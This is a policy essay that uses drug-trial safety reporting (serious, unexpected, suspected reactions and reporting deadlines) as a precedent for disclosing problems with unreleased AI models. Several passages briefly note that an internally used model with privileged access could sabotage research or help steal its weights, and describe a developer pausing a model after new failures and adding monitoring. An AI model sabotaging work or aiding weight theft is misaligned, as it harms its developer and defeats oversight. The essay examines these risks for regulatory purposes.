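# Safety reporting in drug trials as a precedent for reporting on AI models before release

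## How unapproved drugs and unreleased AI models are tested

Anyone who tests an unapproved drug on people must by law tell the government, within days, about certain serious and unexpected harms that the drug may have caused. This duty is called safety reporting. In the United States the reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the European Union has a similar duty. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also test their products and use them in-house before release, and things can go wrong then too. Lawmakers have only recently begun to ask what AI developers should have to disclose about this period. Drug regulators have dealt with a similar question since the early 1960s, so their rules are a natural place to look for a precedent.

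### Why people take drugs that nobody has approved

Researchers test a new drug in the laboratory and on animals before any person takes it. These tests help them find a dose that seems to do some good without poisoning the animal, but cannot establish how a human body will respond. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), which an expert committee wrote after five patients died in a trial of a hepatitis drug, states that no amount of animal testing can replace careful studies in humans. Because patients in a trial take the drug while its effects are still partly unknown, the people running the trial owe them proper care even when it interferes with collecting the data.

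The US regulations on trials of unapproved drugs (eCFR, *Investigational New Drug Application*) describe three phases, which usually follow one another but may overlap. Phase 1 generally involves 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers. Researchers watch them closely to learn how the body processes the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests the drug in patients who have the disease, usually no more than several hundred, to see whether it works and what its common short-term side effects are. Phase 3 enrols several hundred to several thousand people, enough to weigh benefit against risk and to tell doctors how to prescribe the drug.

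The number of patients in each phase limits which harms it can reveal. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in a thousand, the chance of seeing at least one case among n patients is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 8 per cent for 80 patients and about 95 per cent for 3,000. A drug can therefore complete Phase 1 with no recorded harm and still carry a lethal risk, so someone has to watch for harm in every phase and report what they see.

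Four parties share the work of a drug trial. The sponsor, usually a drug company, starts the trial, takes responsibility for it, chooses the investigators, supplies them with the drug and monitors what they do. The investigator is the doctor who runs the trial at a particular site, obtains each patient's consent and is responsible for their safety. An ethics board, which US law calls an institutional review board, must approve the plan before the trial starts and continues to review it afterwards. The regulator, FDA, reviews the sponsor's plans and receives its reports. Under the eCFR rules, an investigator who sees a serious adverse event (any serious medical problem in a person taking the drug, whether or not the drug caused it) must tell the sponsor immediately. The sponsor must then decide whether the event belongs in a report to FDA, and must also tell the investigators at all the other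 sites about significant new risks.

### Permission to test and permission to sell

For a long time, US law controlled the sale of new drugs but barely regulated their testing. *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, by the FDA historian Suzanne White Junod, traces the first controls to 1937, when a company sold a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent, untested on animals or people. More than 100 people died. In response, Congress passed a law in 1938 that required companies to submit safety data before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not respond within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

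The 1938 law also gave FDA authority to write rules for experimental drugs, but the agency did not use that authority to regulate trials until 1961. Until then, testing could be very casual. William Goodrich, who had been FDA's chief lawyer, recalled that company representatives handed samples to local doctors and asked them to write back with their impressions, and that these letters served as evidence.

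Thalidomide exposed the weakness of this arrangement. In 1961, doctors discovered that the drug, a popular sleeping pill in Europe, caused severe birth defects when women took it early in pregnancy. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had doubts about thalidomide and the agency never approved it, so Americans usually tell the story as a success. But the sponsor had already sent samples to thousands of US doctors, who gave them to patients without mentioning that the drug was experimental. According to Junod, more than a dozen thalidomide babies were born in the United States as a result. The ban on selling unapproved drugs had not protected them because the drug was still being tested.

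Congress passed the 1962 Drug Amendments soon afterwards, and FDA followed with detailed rules in 1963. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. The 60-day default ended, so no new drug could go on sale until FDA approved it. Researchers had to obtain informed consent from their subjects, and a sponsor had to file with FDA before giving an unapproved drug to anyone.

That filing is the investigational new drug application, or IND. Federal law bars a company from shipping a drug across state lines without an approved marketing application, and the IND is how a company gets an exemption for research, according to *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, FDA's introduction for sponsors. The IND must contain the results of the animal studies, a description of how the company makes the drug, detailed plans for the trial, and the investigators' qualifications. After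 filing, the sponsor waits 30 days while FDA checks whether the trial would expose people to unreasonable risk.

Junod calls this a system of notification and approval, but "approval" is slightly too strong a word, because FDA usually does not have to approve a trial before it starts. The sponsor may begin after 30 days unless the agency has imposed a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends a trial. The eCFR rules require FDA's written authorisation first only for a narrow class of studies, such as emergency research on patients who cannot consent. Since the 1962 reform, a drug can no longer go on sale just because FDA has not objected, but most trials can still start that way.

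Permission to test a drug gives the sponsor few commercial rights. The sponsor may not advertise the drug as safe or effective for the use under study, sell it, or test the market for it. Charging patients in a trial requires FDA's prior written consent, and the sponsor may recover only the direct cost of supplying the drug. The sponsor also may not prolong a trial once it has enough data to apply for approval, since that would let it use the testing exemption to market the drug without approval.

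### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the initial training run, which often lasts months, the developer's computers process vast amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's numerical values, called weights, until it predicts that data well. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions, carry out long tasks and refuse certain requests.

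Evaluation starts before training ends. Staff and outside testers measure what the model can do, including dangerous things such as finding and exploiting security flaws, and look for signs that it will behave badly when allowed to act on its own. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version without the public product's safety restrictions, because those restrictions can hide what the model can do.

The next stage is internal use, in which employees use the model for work inside the company, often while evaluation is still going on. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) collects what outsiders know about how long this stage lasts. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for roughly six months before the public launch. Less is known about GPT-5. An outside testing group had access for three weeks before release, and OpenAI's staff may have had it for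 longer. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. It then released the model only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, and had no plan to sell it generally, because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws.

An AI model can cause harm while its developer is using it only internally. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models often have access that customers' copies could not have, including to the developer's training systems, security controls and model weights. A model with this access could sabotage research or help someone steal the weights. Some models may never be released, but they could still do this harm.

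Internal use resembles a drug trial in that the product has real effects before anyone outside the company has judged it safe, but the commercial incentives differ. A sponsor cannot profit from selling a drug that is still under an IND, so it has a strong reason to finish the trial and apply for approval. An AI developer benefits as soon as the unreleased model writes useful code or speeds up research on its successor. Delaney and colleagues expect some companies to become more reluctant to release such models, for fear of helping competitors. If they are right, a rule that takes effect only at release would miss more and more of the risk.

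### The developer knows first

In both fields, the organisation that makes the product learns of a danger before anyone else. An investigator in a drug trial sees only the patients at one site. If two patients in different cities develop liver failure, each doctor may think it is bad luck, but the sponsor receives both reports. FDA staff don't see the patients, so they depend on what the sponsor sends them unless they inspect the records themselves.

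The imbalance is greater in AI. In a drug trial, the doctors who give the drug have duties of their own, and an ethics board has seen the plan. When a developer tries out a model on its own staff and computers, every witness may be an employee and every record may be on the company's computers. Delaney and colleagues quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the science: "very little is publicly known about internal deployments".

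OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long stretches. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had learned, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. The Institute of Medicine committee made a similar point about animal studies when it wrote that tests done before real use cannot substitute for it. OpenAI seems to have handled the episode sensibly, but outsiders know about it because the company wrote it up, and the company decided how much to disclose.

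A developer in this position also has a reason not to report a bad finding, since it can delay a product or alarm investors. The people who must judge whether the finding is bad enough to mention often work for the company that would lose money from the delay. Even an honest person tends to find an ambiguous result less worrying after spending years on the product.

### Reporting, inspection and approval

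Governments have several ways of reducing this gap in knowledge, and debates about "an FDA for AI" tend to run them together.

Reporting means that the company must tell the authority what it has found, even if the authority has not asked or suspected anything. A report does not by itself halt anything. Drug sponsors must send FDA an annual report on the progress of their trials. They must also send an expedited report within days when a single finding meets the legal test. FDA's *IND Application Reporting* explains that the test is whether the harm is serious, unexpected and possibly due to the drug.

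Under the eCFR rules, FDA officers may inspect and copy sponsors' and investigators' trial records at any reasonable time. Inspections guard against selective reporting by companies, but they only help if the inspectors know where to look and have enough time.

Approval requires the company to wait for the authority's decision. It is the most powerful of these tools and the most burdensome, because the authority has to understand the product well enough to judge it and delays hold back good products as well as bad ones.

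A government can adopt any of these without the others. Current US federal policy on AI provides for access without approval. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, explains that developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. The IND period is also 30 days, but an IND is compulsory, and FDA can use the time to stop the trial. By its own terms, the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. The White House finalised the framework in August but had still not published it when CBS News' *White House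 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

Much of the earlier interest in FDA as a model for AI was about approval. In May 2023 the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus asked the US Senate for "a safety review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment". The fullest study of the idea from that year, *Safe before sale* (2023) by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew mostly on FDA's treatment of high-risk medical devices and recommended requiring approval before a model goes on the market. It listed other measures separately, including strong powers of investigation and a duty to disclose incidents and near misses. It also acknowledged that FDA judges a product for a particular use, which a general-purpose model lacks, and that the cost of compliance could favour the largest companies.

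Those objections apply most strongly to approval. An authority would need an agreed standard of what counts as safe enough to approve a model, and no such standard exists for general-purpose AI. It needs much less to receive a report that a model did something dangerous and unforeseen, so the duty to report seems like the easiest part of drug regulation to borrow.

In drug law, however, the duty to report depends on the rest of the regulatory system. FDA already holds the trial plan and the animal data when a report arrives, so its reviewers can tell whether the news is surprising. They can also inspect the records behind it. A sponsor that fails to report risks losing the IND, and with it the right to test the drug. An AI developer in the United States needs no such federal permission to train a model or use it in-house, so regulators would have no existing file to compare a report against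 and no permission to withdraw. It is an open question whether lawmakers can apply the duty to AI without the rest of that system and, if not, how much of the rest they would need to include.

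## Which harms must be reported: serious, unexpected and suspected

People in drug trials fall ill, break bones and die for many reasons unrelated to the drug. US law calls any such illness, injury or death an adverse event, whatever its cause. Under eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the current US rule, the sponsor has to send FDA an expedited report about a patient's adverse event only if the event is serious and unexpected and there is some evidence that the drug caused it.

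The EU applies the same tests and calls an event that meets them a suspected unexpected serious adverse reaction, or SUSAR. In *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021), its draft guidance on the rule, FDA asked sponsors to send an expedited report only if the event met all three tests. *FDA finalizes safety reporting guidances for sponsors and investigators* (Eglovitch, 2025) quotes the final version of December 2025, which keeps this condition almost word for word. Events that fail a test may still have to appear in the sponsor's annual report.

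### Serious

"Serious" refers to what happens to the patient. Under the US rules in the eCFR, an event is serious if the patient dies, is at immediate risk of death, goes into hospital or stays there longer, or suffers lasting or significant incapacity. Birth defects also count, as do events that doctors have to treat to prevent one of these outcomes, such as an allergic attack on the airways that needs intensive treatment at home. The EU list is nearly identical.

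"Severe", unlike "serious", describes how intense an event is. The British government's guidance *Clinical trials for medicines*, which covers rules very close to the EU's, gives the example of a headache. It may be severe enough to stop someone doing everyday things, but it isn't serious if the patient needs no hospital care and recovers fully. But a fairly mild faint is serious if doctors have to admit the patient overnight.

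An event is life-threatening only if it put the patient in immediate danger of death, not if a more severe version could have killed someone. FDA gives the example of seizures. A seizure that does not stop, the most extreme form, is life-threatening, but not all seizures are. The distinction matters because sponsors have less time to report a life-threatening reaction.

### Unexpected

An event is "unexpected" if it is not in the reference safety information, the sponsor's list of reactions it expects from the drug. This list is usually in the investigator's brochure, which the sponsor writes before a trial to summarise for the doctors what it knows about the drug. If the drug is on sale for another use, the list may instead be the side-effects section of its official product summary. The US rule also compares events with the brochure, but does not use the term "reference safety information".

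A reaction counts as expected only if the brochure lists it as specifically, and in as severe a form, as it occurred. Under the eCFR rules, for example, hepatic necrosis (death of liver tissue) is unexpected if the brochure mentions only hepatitis (inflammation of the liver) or raised liver enzymes, because necrosis is more severe. Similarly, if the brochure lists only strokes in general, a stroke caused by a travelling blood clot is unexpected because it is more specific. The extra detail may show how the drug causes harm.

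A reaction can be predicted and still count as unexpected. ACE inhibitors, a class of blood pressure drugs, are known to cause angioedema, a sudden swelling beneath the skin that can block the throat. The brochure for a new ACE inhibitor would mention this as an effect of the class, but FDA treats a case in the trial as unexpected until the brochure lists angioedema as a reaction to the new drug itself. It treats harms seen only in animals the same way. The first human case would surprise few people, but it is the first time the predicted harm has been observed in someone taking the drug.

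FDA says people have confused "expected" with "anticipated". In a cancer trial, some deaths from the disease are anticipated, but they are not expected in the legal sense, because the brochure lists only reactions that the drug is thought to cause. A cancer death therefore counts as unexpected, but it usually doesn't have to be reported because there is no evidence that the drug caused it.

The sponsor writes the list, and a longer list means fewer expedited reports. The rules therefore restrict what can go on it. FDA says the brochure should leave out events that the drug probably did not cause. In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) limits the list to events already observed with the active substance. The British guidance goes into more detail:

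- A reaction that has happened only once does not usually qualify for the list.
- Vague entries such as "infections" are unacceptable, because they would cover too much.
- A fatal reaction is usually unexpected even if earlier patients have died of it.
- The regulator must authorise a new list before the sponsor can use it.

Under the EU regulation, whether a reaction was expected depends on the version of the list of expected reactions in force when it occurred. A sponsor therefore cannot add a reaction to the list after a patient has suffered it and then treat that case as expected. A similar duty for AI developers would need an equivalent list, written before testing, because otherwise whether a harm was "unexpected" would depend on what developers remembered predicting.

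### Suspected

Doctors can rarely prove that a drug caused one patient's illness, so the rule requires only a "reasonable possibility" that it did, which the eCFR text defines as "evidence to suggest a causal relationship". FDA once proposed a much lower threshold, under which an event would count if nobody could rule out the drug as its cause. Nearly all the comments on that definition opposed it, according to FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010), the rule that settled the present wording. Many commenters pointed out that nobody can ever completely rule out a drug, so sponsors would have had to report almost every serious and unexpected event. FDA agreed that the definition was too broad.

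The rule gives three examples of sufficient evidence:

- A single case of something that is rare and strongly associated with drugs. Examples are angioedema, liver injury and Stevens-Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels.
- One or more cases of something that drugs do not commonly cause but that is rare among the people taking this one, such as a ruptured tendon. FDA says one case may be enough if the timing is striking or the problem comes back when the patient takes the drug again. Often the sponsor will need more than one.
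- An aggregate analysis, which compares groups of patients, showing that a common event happens more often among those who take the drug.

Many trials are blinded, meaning that neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. When a single case could be enough for a report, FDA ordinarily expects the sponsor to find out what that patient took. If it was a placebo, the sponsor sends no report, since the drug cannot have caused the event.

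### Four invented cases

Suppose a company is testing a new arthritis drug on people over 65. Its brochure for the drug lists one serious reaction, hepatitis, which occurs in about one patient in a hundred. Four patients have medical problems during the trial, and all four turn out to have taken the drug rather than the placebo.

Anna, a trial participant, is admitted to hospital three weeks after her first dose, and tests show liver necrosis, meaning that part of her liver has died. The event is serious because she was admitted to hospital. It is unexpected because the investigator's brochure lists hepatitis but not necrosis. FDA also includes liver injury among the events for which a single case is enough evidence to suspect the drug. The event therefore meets all three criteria, and the company must send an expedited report.

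Ben gets a pounding headache an hour after each dose and has to lie down until it passes. The headaches stop when he stops taking the drug and return when he starts again, so there is good evidence that the drug is responsible. The brochure does not list headaches. But Ben does not need hospital treatment and suffers no lasting harm, so the event is not serious and the company does not have to send an expedited report.

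Carla develops hepatitis and spends four days in hospital. The event is serious, and the drug may well have caused it. However, her illness is no worse and no more specific than the hepatitis described in the brochure, so it is expected. The company records the case and adds it to its count of hepatitis cases.

David, who is 78, has a heart attack four months into the trial. The heart attack is serious, and it is unexpected because the brochure does not mention heart attacks. But men his age also have heart attacks without taking arthritis drugs, and nothing about the timing or course of David's suggests that the drug caused it. The company therefore sends no expedited report about him. It must still check whether heart attacks are more common in the treated group than in the placebo group.

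### Who decides, and what happens when they disagree

If David's doctor believes the drug caused the heart attack and the company does not, US and EU rules lead to different results.

In the United States, the sponsor decides whether the drug is a suspected cause. The investigator must give an opinion on causation, and the sponsor should consider it. But FDA tells sponsors not to send an expedited report if the investigator suspects the drug and the sponsor's own evaluation finds no evidence that the drug caused the harm. If the sponsor finds such evidence and the investigator does not, the sponsor must report. The sponsor would not report David's heart attack to FDA as an individual case.

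Since the 2010 rule, investigators have had to pass every serious adverse event to the sponsor. Before that, they passed on only the events they thought were probably due to the drug. *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explains that an investigator often cannot consult the full safety database in time to judge what caused an isolated event.

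In the EU, a reaction counts as suspected if either the investigator or the sponsor suspects the drug caused it. Under the European Parliament and Council regulation, the sponsor may not downgrade the investigator's assessment. If the sponsor disagrees, it must send both opinions with the report. The sponsor may upgrade an assessment from unrelated to related, according to CCMO, the Dutch authority for medical research on people. If nobody can reach a view on causation after the sponsor has pressed the investigator for one, the sponsor must treat the event as related. David's heart attack would therefore be a SUSAR.

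The difference can show up within a single trial. If a trial has a site in the EU, the European Parliament and Council require the sponsor to report SUSARs from all the trial's sites, including those outside the EU. So if David lived in Boston and his trial also had a site in Rotterdam, European regulators could receive a report about him that FDA did not.

In 2003, FDA proposed the European approach, which requires a report if either the sponsor or the investigator suspects that the drug caused the harm, but its 2010 rule dropped this requirement. The US rule leaves the decision to the sponsor, which has the most data but also stands to lose money if the drug looks dangerous. The European rule prevents a company from overruling a worried doctor, but will produce more reports based on one doctor's impression of one patient. The US approach seems reasonable as long as FDA can check the sponsor's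 decisions, which it can do by inspecting the sponsor's files, including the investigator's opinion. Without inspections, the European rule would be safer.

The other two tests leave the parties less to argue about. In both systems the sponsor decides whether a reaction is unexpected, but must do so by comparing it with the written list. US law treats an event as serious if either the sponsor or the doctor considers it serious. Some commenters on FDA's proposal objected that the doctor who sees the patient is the best judge of whether an event is life-threatening. FDA replied that these events are so important for spotting safety problems that the sponsor should be able to classify one as life-threatening even when the doctor does not.

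### Findings that need no injured patient

The three tests apply to something that has happened to a patient. US sponsors must also send expedited reports about certain findings that do not depend on any one patient's injury, including some that involve no injury.

The sponsor must report findings from other studies that suggest a significant risk to people taking the drug, regardless of who ran the study or whether it took place under an IND. The finding might come from a survey of patients abroad or from the combined results of several trials. FDA gives the example of a drug that significantly prolongs the QT interval, a measurement of the heart's electrical cycle. The patients in the study may have felt nothing, but a long QT interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm.

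The same duty applies to animal and laboratory tests. The eCFR rules mention signs that a drug damages genes, causes cancer or harms a developing fetus, as well as significant organ damage "at or near the expected human exposure". The dose matters because almost any substance will poison an animal at a high enough dose. FDA lets the sponsor judge whether a result suggests a real risk to people or is too preliminary to interpret without repeating the experiment. This discretion is sensible because many early results turn out to be wrong, but it also gives a reluctant sponsor an excuse to delay reporting.

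The rule makes the vague phrase "significant risk" more concrete by describing a finding that would ordinarily lead the sponsor to change the trial plan, the consent form, the brochure or another part of how it runs the trial. FDA's examples include watching patients more closely, excluding some of them, and pausing enrolment. A sponsor that takes such steps because of a new result will therefore find it hard to argue that the result was too minor to report.

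Sponsors must promptly review all the safety information they obtain or receive, including unpublished papers and reports from foreign regulators, so they cannot avoid the duty to report by ignoring other people's research.

The last of these duties concerns reactions that are already on the list. Carla's hepatitis was expected in about one patient in a hundred. If the company now finds it in four in a hundred, the drug is more dangerous than the brochure suggests, even though no single case is surprising. Under the eCFR rules, the sponsor must tell FDA when a serious suspected reaction occurs more often than the brochure or trial plan states, if the difference is "clinically important". Without this duty, a sponsor could list a reaction once and never have to send another expedited report about it, however common it became. The EU covers this in its definition of "unexpected", which takes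 account of whether an event adds significant information about how often a known reaction occurs.

FDA has set no numerical threshold for a clinically important increase. The sponsor has to consider how large the increase is, how bad the reaction is, which patients are in the study, and whether the increase persists over time and across trials. Sometimes the brochure gives no rate to compare with. To prevent this, the British guidance does not allow "not known" as a frequency in the reference safety information.

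The duty to report findings from animal and laboratory tests is probably the closest match to what AI developers would have to report. A test can show that a model has both the ability and the tendency to do something dangerous without anyone being hurt, and a rule that required reports only after an injury would miss that result.

### Outcomes that the trial is designed to count

Some trials measure whether a drug prevents death or a major illness. The outcome used to judge whether the drug works is called the trial's endpoint. In a trial of a heart drug whose endpoint is death, many patients may die. Every death is serious, but sponsors do not ordinarily send expedited reports about these deaths. The eCFR rules require sponsors to report endpoints as the trial plan describes.

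EU sponsors must state in the trial plan which serious events they will treat as part of the disease and leave out of expedited reporting. One reason for leaving these events out is that a single death from heart disease is almost no evidence about the safety of a heart drug. The other is that, to report them, the sponsor would have to keep finding out which patients had received the drug. The European Parliament and Council regulation warns that a trial's integrity may suffer if sponsors systematically break the blind in this way. Doctors who know what a patient is taking may treat that patient or judge the results differently.

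Someone still has to monitor the deaths, usually an independent data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who follow the endpoint results while the trial is running. If too many patients are dying in the treated group, the committee can notice it without the company or the doctors learning which patients are taking the drug.

The exclusion does not apply when there is evidence that the drug caused a particular death. If a patient takes a first dose and dies of anaphylaxis, a violent allergic reaction, the sponsor must report it even though death is the endpoint. FDA says the same about a death from hepatic necrosis. These deaths stand out because heart disease does not cause them. A drug that kills people in the same way as the disease is much harder to recognise, because each death looks like one that would have happened anyway.

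## When reports are due and who receives them

The patient's doctor reports a harmful reaction to the sponsor, which reports it to the regulator if it meets the three tests. In the United States, the sponsor also sends the report to the other doctors using the drug, who pass it to their ethics boards.

### From the doctor to the sponsor

US investigators must report serious adverse events to the sponsor immediately, but FDA's 2012 guidance, *Safety Reporting Requirements for INDs and BA/BE Studies*, allowed about a day for gathering the facts. In the EU, the law itself gives investigators 24 hours from learning of the event, under the clinical trials regulation's chapter *Safety Reporting in the Context of a Clinical Trial*.

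The moment a doctor learns of an event is not always clear. The National Cancer Institute, a US government body that runs cancer trials, also gives its investigators 24 hours to report, but the period starts only when the doctor has enough basic information to assess the event and has judged it serious. In the institute's example, a relative's phone call saying that a patient is in hospital does not start the period by itself.

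Both systems let the trial plan set a slower timetable for some known reactions, although in the United States FDA must agree to it. Many cancer drugs, for example, are known to harm the blood, and the sponsor would learn little from an urgent report of every such case. In the EU, an investigator who learns after the trial that a former participant has had a serious event, and suspects the drug, must still tell the sponsor.

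### Seven days and fifteen days

If a suspected and unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor has 7 calendar days to tell the regulator. For other reactions that meet the three tests, it has 15 days. The United States and the EU set the same time limits, but the 15-day period can start much later in the United States.

Under the federal rules in the eCFR, the 7 days start when the sponsor first receives the information. Within that week, the sponsor must also decide whether there is evidence that the drug was responsible. The 15 days start on the day the sponsor determines that the information qualifies for reporting. FDA explained in its 2012 guidance that this later start is meant for harms that become apparent only after several cases. If the 15 days started with the first case, they could end before anyone had reason to suspect the drug.

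A company can delay its deadline by taking longer to decide whether a report is required. FDA has partly limited this. When a single case is enough evidence, as with liver injury, FDA's 2012 guidance called for a report within 15 days of first receipt. FDA's web page for sponsors applies that starting point to all 15-day reports, but the regulation does not. For harms that take several cases to recognise, FDA wants the sponsor to decide in advance how often to review its safety information. No rule limits how many days the decision to report may take. The same gap would matter equally in AI, where a developer may need time to work out what a model did.

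In the EU, both limits run from the day the sponsor becomes aware of the reaction. *Annex III Safety Reporting*, the technical part of the regulation, calls this day zero and defines it as the day the sponsor has a minimum set of facts:

- the trial's EU number and the sponsor's own study number
- a patient, identified by a code
- an identifiable person who reported the event
- the reaction
- the suspected drug
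- an opinion on whether the drug caused the reaction

The reporting period can start before the sponsor has the patient's full medical history. If the sponsor's 7-day report is incomplete, it has 8 more days to complete it. If a reaction first seems less dangerous but turns out to be life-threatening, the sponsor has 7 days to report it after learning that it is life-threatening.

Because the deadlines are so short, some reports will attribute harm to a drug that is later found not to have caused it. The eCFR rules therefore state that a safety report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, and that the sponsor may deny that it did.

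### Two cases with dates

Suppose the arthritis trial from the previous section has sites in Boston and Rotterdam, so the company must report to both FDA and the European authorities. On Monday 2 March 2026, Anna goes into hospital in Boston with liver necrosis, and her doctor believes she could die at any moment. The company receives the doctor's report on 3 March. It contains the minimum facts the EU requires but no blood test results. On 24 March, after sending its reports, the company learns from a further test that Anna also has a virus that can damage the liver.

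Emma, another Boston patient, ruptures a tendon and needs surgery in hospital. Her doctor suspects the drug. The company receives the report on 7 April, but its staff think one case is too little evidence. On 12 May, the company learns that Frank, a patient in Rotterdam, has also ruptured a tendon and that his doctor suspects the drug. The company reviews the two cases together and decides on 20 May that the drug may be the cause.

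| What the company must send | Deadline for FDA | Deadline in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| First report on Anna | 10 March | 10 March |
| Complete report on Anna | 18 March | 18 March |
| Follow-up on Anna's virus | 8 April | 8 April |
| Report on Emma | 4 June | 22 April |
| Report on Frank | 4 June | 27 May |

Anna's deadlines are the same in both systems because her reaction is life-threatening, so both count from 3 March. The fuller report is also due on the same day, because FDA excuses the sponsor from a second report by day 15 only if the first was complete. The news about the virus starts a new 15-day period in the EU. In the United States, the sponsor must send relevant new information as soon as it is available, and within 15 days at the latest.

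European regulators hear about Emma six weeks before FDA has to be told, because her doctor's suspicion is enough to require a report to them. If Frank had never been injured, FDA might not have received an expedited report about her, as with David's heart attack.

### What the regulators do with a report

In the United States, the report goes to the FDA review division that handles the drug's IND. A sponsor testing the drug under several INDs should send the report to each of them. The reviewers may ask for more data, which the sponsor must supply within 15 days. They can also change what the sponsor has to report. If one patient develops Stevens-Johnson syndrome, for example, FDA may then require expedited reports of milder rashes, which would not normally qualify.

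The eCFR rules require the sponsor to list in each report all the earlier safety reports it has sent FDA about similar reactions, and to analyse what the new case means in light of them, so that a reviewer knows whether a ruptured tendon is the first or the fifth. FDA says this analysis must cover all the sponsor's INDs for the drug, and should also consider events in the placebo group and in studies done after the drug went on sale. If a third patient ruptures a tendon, the company must mention Emma and Frank in its report and say whether the three cases together make the drug look more dangerous.

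EU sponsors send reports to EudraVigilance, a database run by the European Medicines Agency. The agency forwards them to the countries where the trial is running, and the national authorities cooperate in assessing them. Sponsors should not also send the reports to the national authorities, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Reporting of suspected serious unexpected adverse reactions to the EudraVigilance database* (2024). A small sponsor that lacks the means to use the database may, by agreement, report to the country where the reaction happened. That country's authority then enters the case in the database.

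EudraVigilance also receives some cases from trials with no European site. If the arthritis company runs another trial of the same active substance only in Brazil, it must report the SUSARs from that trial too. The duty extends to trials run by companies with the same parent and by partners formally developing the drug with the sponsor. Otherwise, European authorities could oversee a trial in Rotterdam without knowing that the same substance had injured people in São Paulo.

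The European Medicines Agency's *Reporting safety information on clinical trials* directs sponsors to report important new animal or laboratory data through the Clinical Trials Information System rather than EudraVigilance, because the data do not describe a reaction in a patient. Sponsors also use that system to report urgent steps they have taken to protect patients. In the US, sponsors send FDA significant animal findings as IND safety reports within 15 days, the same limit as for patients' reactions.

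Until recently, sponsors sent FDA their case reports as PDF files, which the agency called "inefficient and labor intensive" to review and track (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA shifts IND safety reporting over to FAERS in finalized guidance*). Since 1 April 2026, FDA has required commercial sponsors that send individual cases from their own databases to use an international format called E2B(R3), in which each fact has its own field. The reports go into FDA's Adverse Event Monitoring System, and companies without the software can type them into a web form. EudraVigilance has used the same format since 2022. Findings from animal tests and pooled studies still need a written narrative because they do not describe a single patient.

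### Other doctors and ethics boards

US sponsors must also send each safety report to all the investigators to whom they supply the drug, including those abroad and those running their own studies with it. For a life-threatening reaction, the 7-day limit applies only to the report to FDA, so the other investigators may hear up to 8 days after that deadline.

A doctor who receives such a report has to consider what it means for patients at their own site. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tells its investigators to ask whether to change the consent form or the trial plan, and whether to inform participants. If Anna's case reached a doctor in Chicago, that doctor might test patients' livers more often or exclude people with liver disease.

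US and European regulators disagree about how much the doctors running a trial, called investigators, should see. FDA's 2012 guidance said that reports to investigators should ordinarily reveal whether the patient took the drug, because this may affect how they treat other patients. It argued that such cases would be too few to spoil a trial. The European Commission's *Clinical Trials Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 Questions & Answers* (2025) says investigators usually should not receive individual reports, because these reveal which treatment the patient is taking, and investigators mainly need to know how the drug's overall safety has changed. It suggests sending them a list of the reactions in their own country, with a summary of the drug's current risks and benefits. A doctor with ten patients will probably learn more from the summary than from individual reports, but only if the sponsor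 writes it promptly and candidly.

American investigators must then send the reports to their ethics boards. NIH used to ask for only those that revealed a new problem for the study or might affect patients' willingness to take part. *Investigator Responsibilities*, FDA's December 2025 guidance for doctors, treats everything that meets the criteria for an IND safety report as an "unanticipated problem", which investigators must report to the board. FDA confirmed this when NIH staff asked about it, according to NIH's *Guidance on submitting IND safety reports to the IRB*. NIH now requires its investigators to submit every IND safety report within 7 days.

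After WCG, a large commercial ethics board, receives the report, an expert generally reviews it within a week, according to WCG's *How Should Sponsors, Investigators, and IRBs Navigate the FDA's Updated IND Safety Reporting Guidance?* The board then considers whether the study needs changes to keep its approval. It must also make sure that FDA knows about the problem, so it sends FDA the report itself unless it has evidence that someone has already told the agency.

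One report can therefore create a lot of work. *FDA's Updated IND Safety Reporting Guidance* (FitzGerald, Garimella and Grant, 2026) illustrates this with a well-known cancer drug, for which a single report reaches about 200 studies and 1,500 sites and leads to thousands of submissions and reviews. To reduce duplication, a sponsor can agree to send the report to the ethics board on the investigators' behalf.

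European sponsors do not send reports directly to ethics committees. Each country decides whether its committees take part when the national authorities assess the reports.

### The annual safety report

Expedited reports leave out most of what goes wrong in a trial, including serious reactions that the sponsor expected. In the EU, sponsors must cover these in an annual safety report on each drug they are testing. The European Commission asks for a list of the year's serious adverse reactions, a running total of all serious adverse events since trials began, and a list of patients who died or dropped out in connection with an adverse event. The sponsor must also assess the drug's overall safety and explain how it is managing the risks.

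The reporting year starts on the anniversary of the sponsor's first permission to test the drug anywhere in the world, and the report is due within 60 days of the year's end. If that permission came on 6 December, the year ends on 5 December and the report is due by 3 February. The sponsor must file a report each year until its last European trial of the drug ends. It does not have to file one if its only trial of the drug lasts less than a year.

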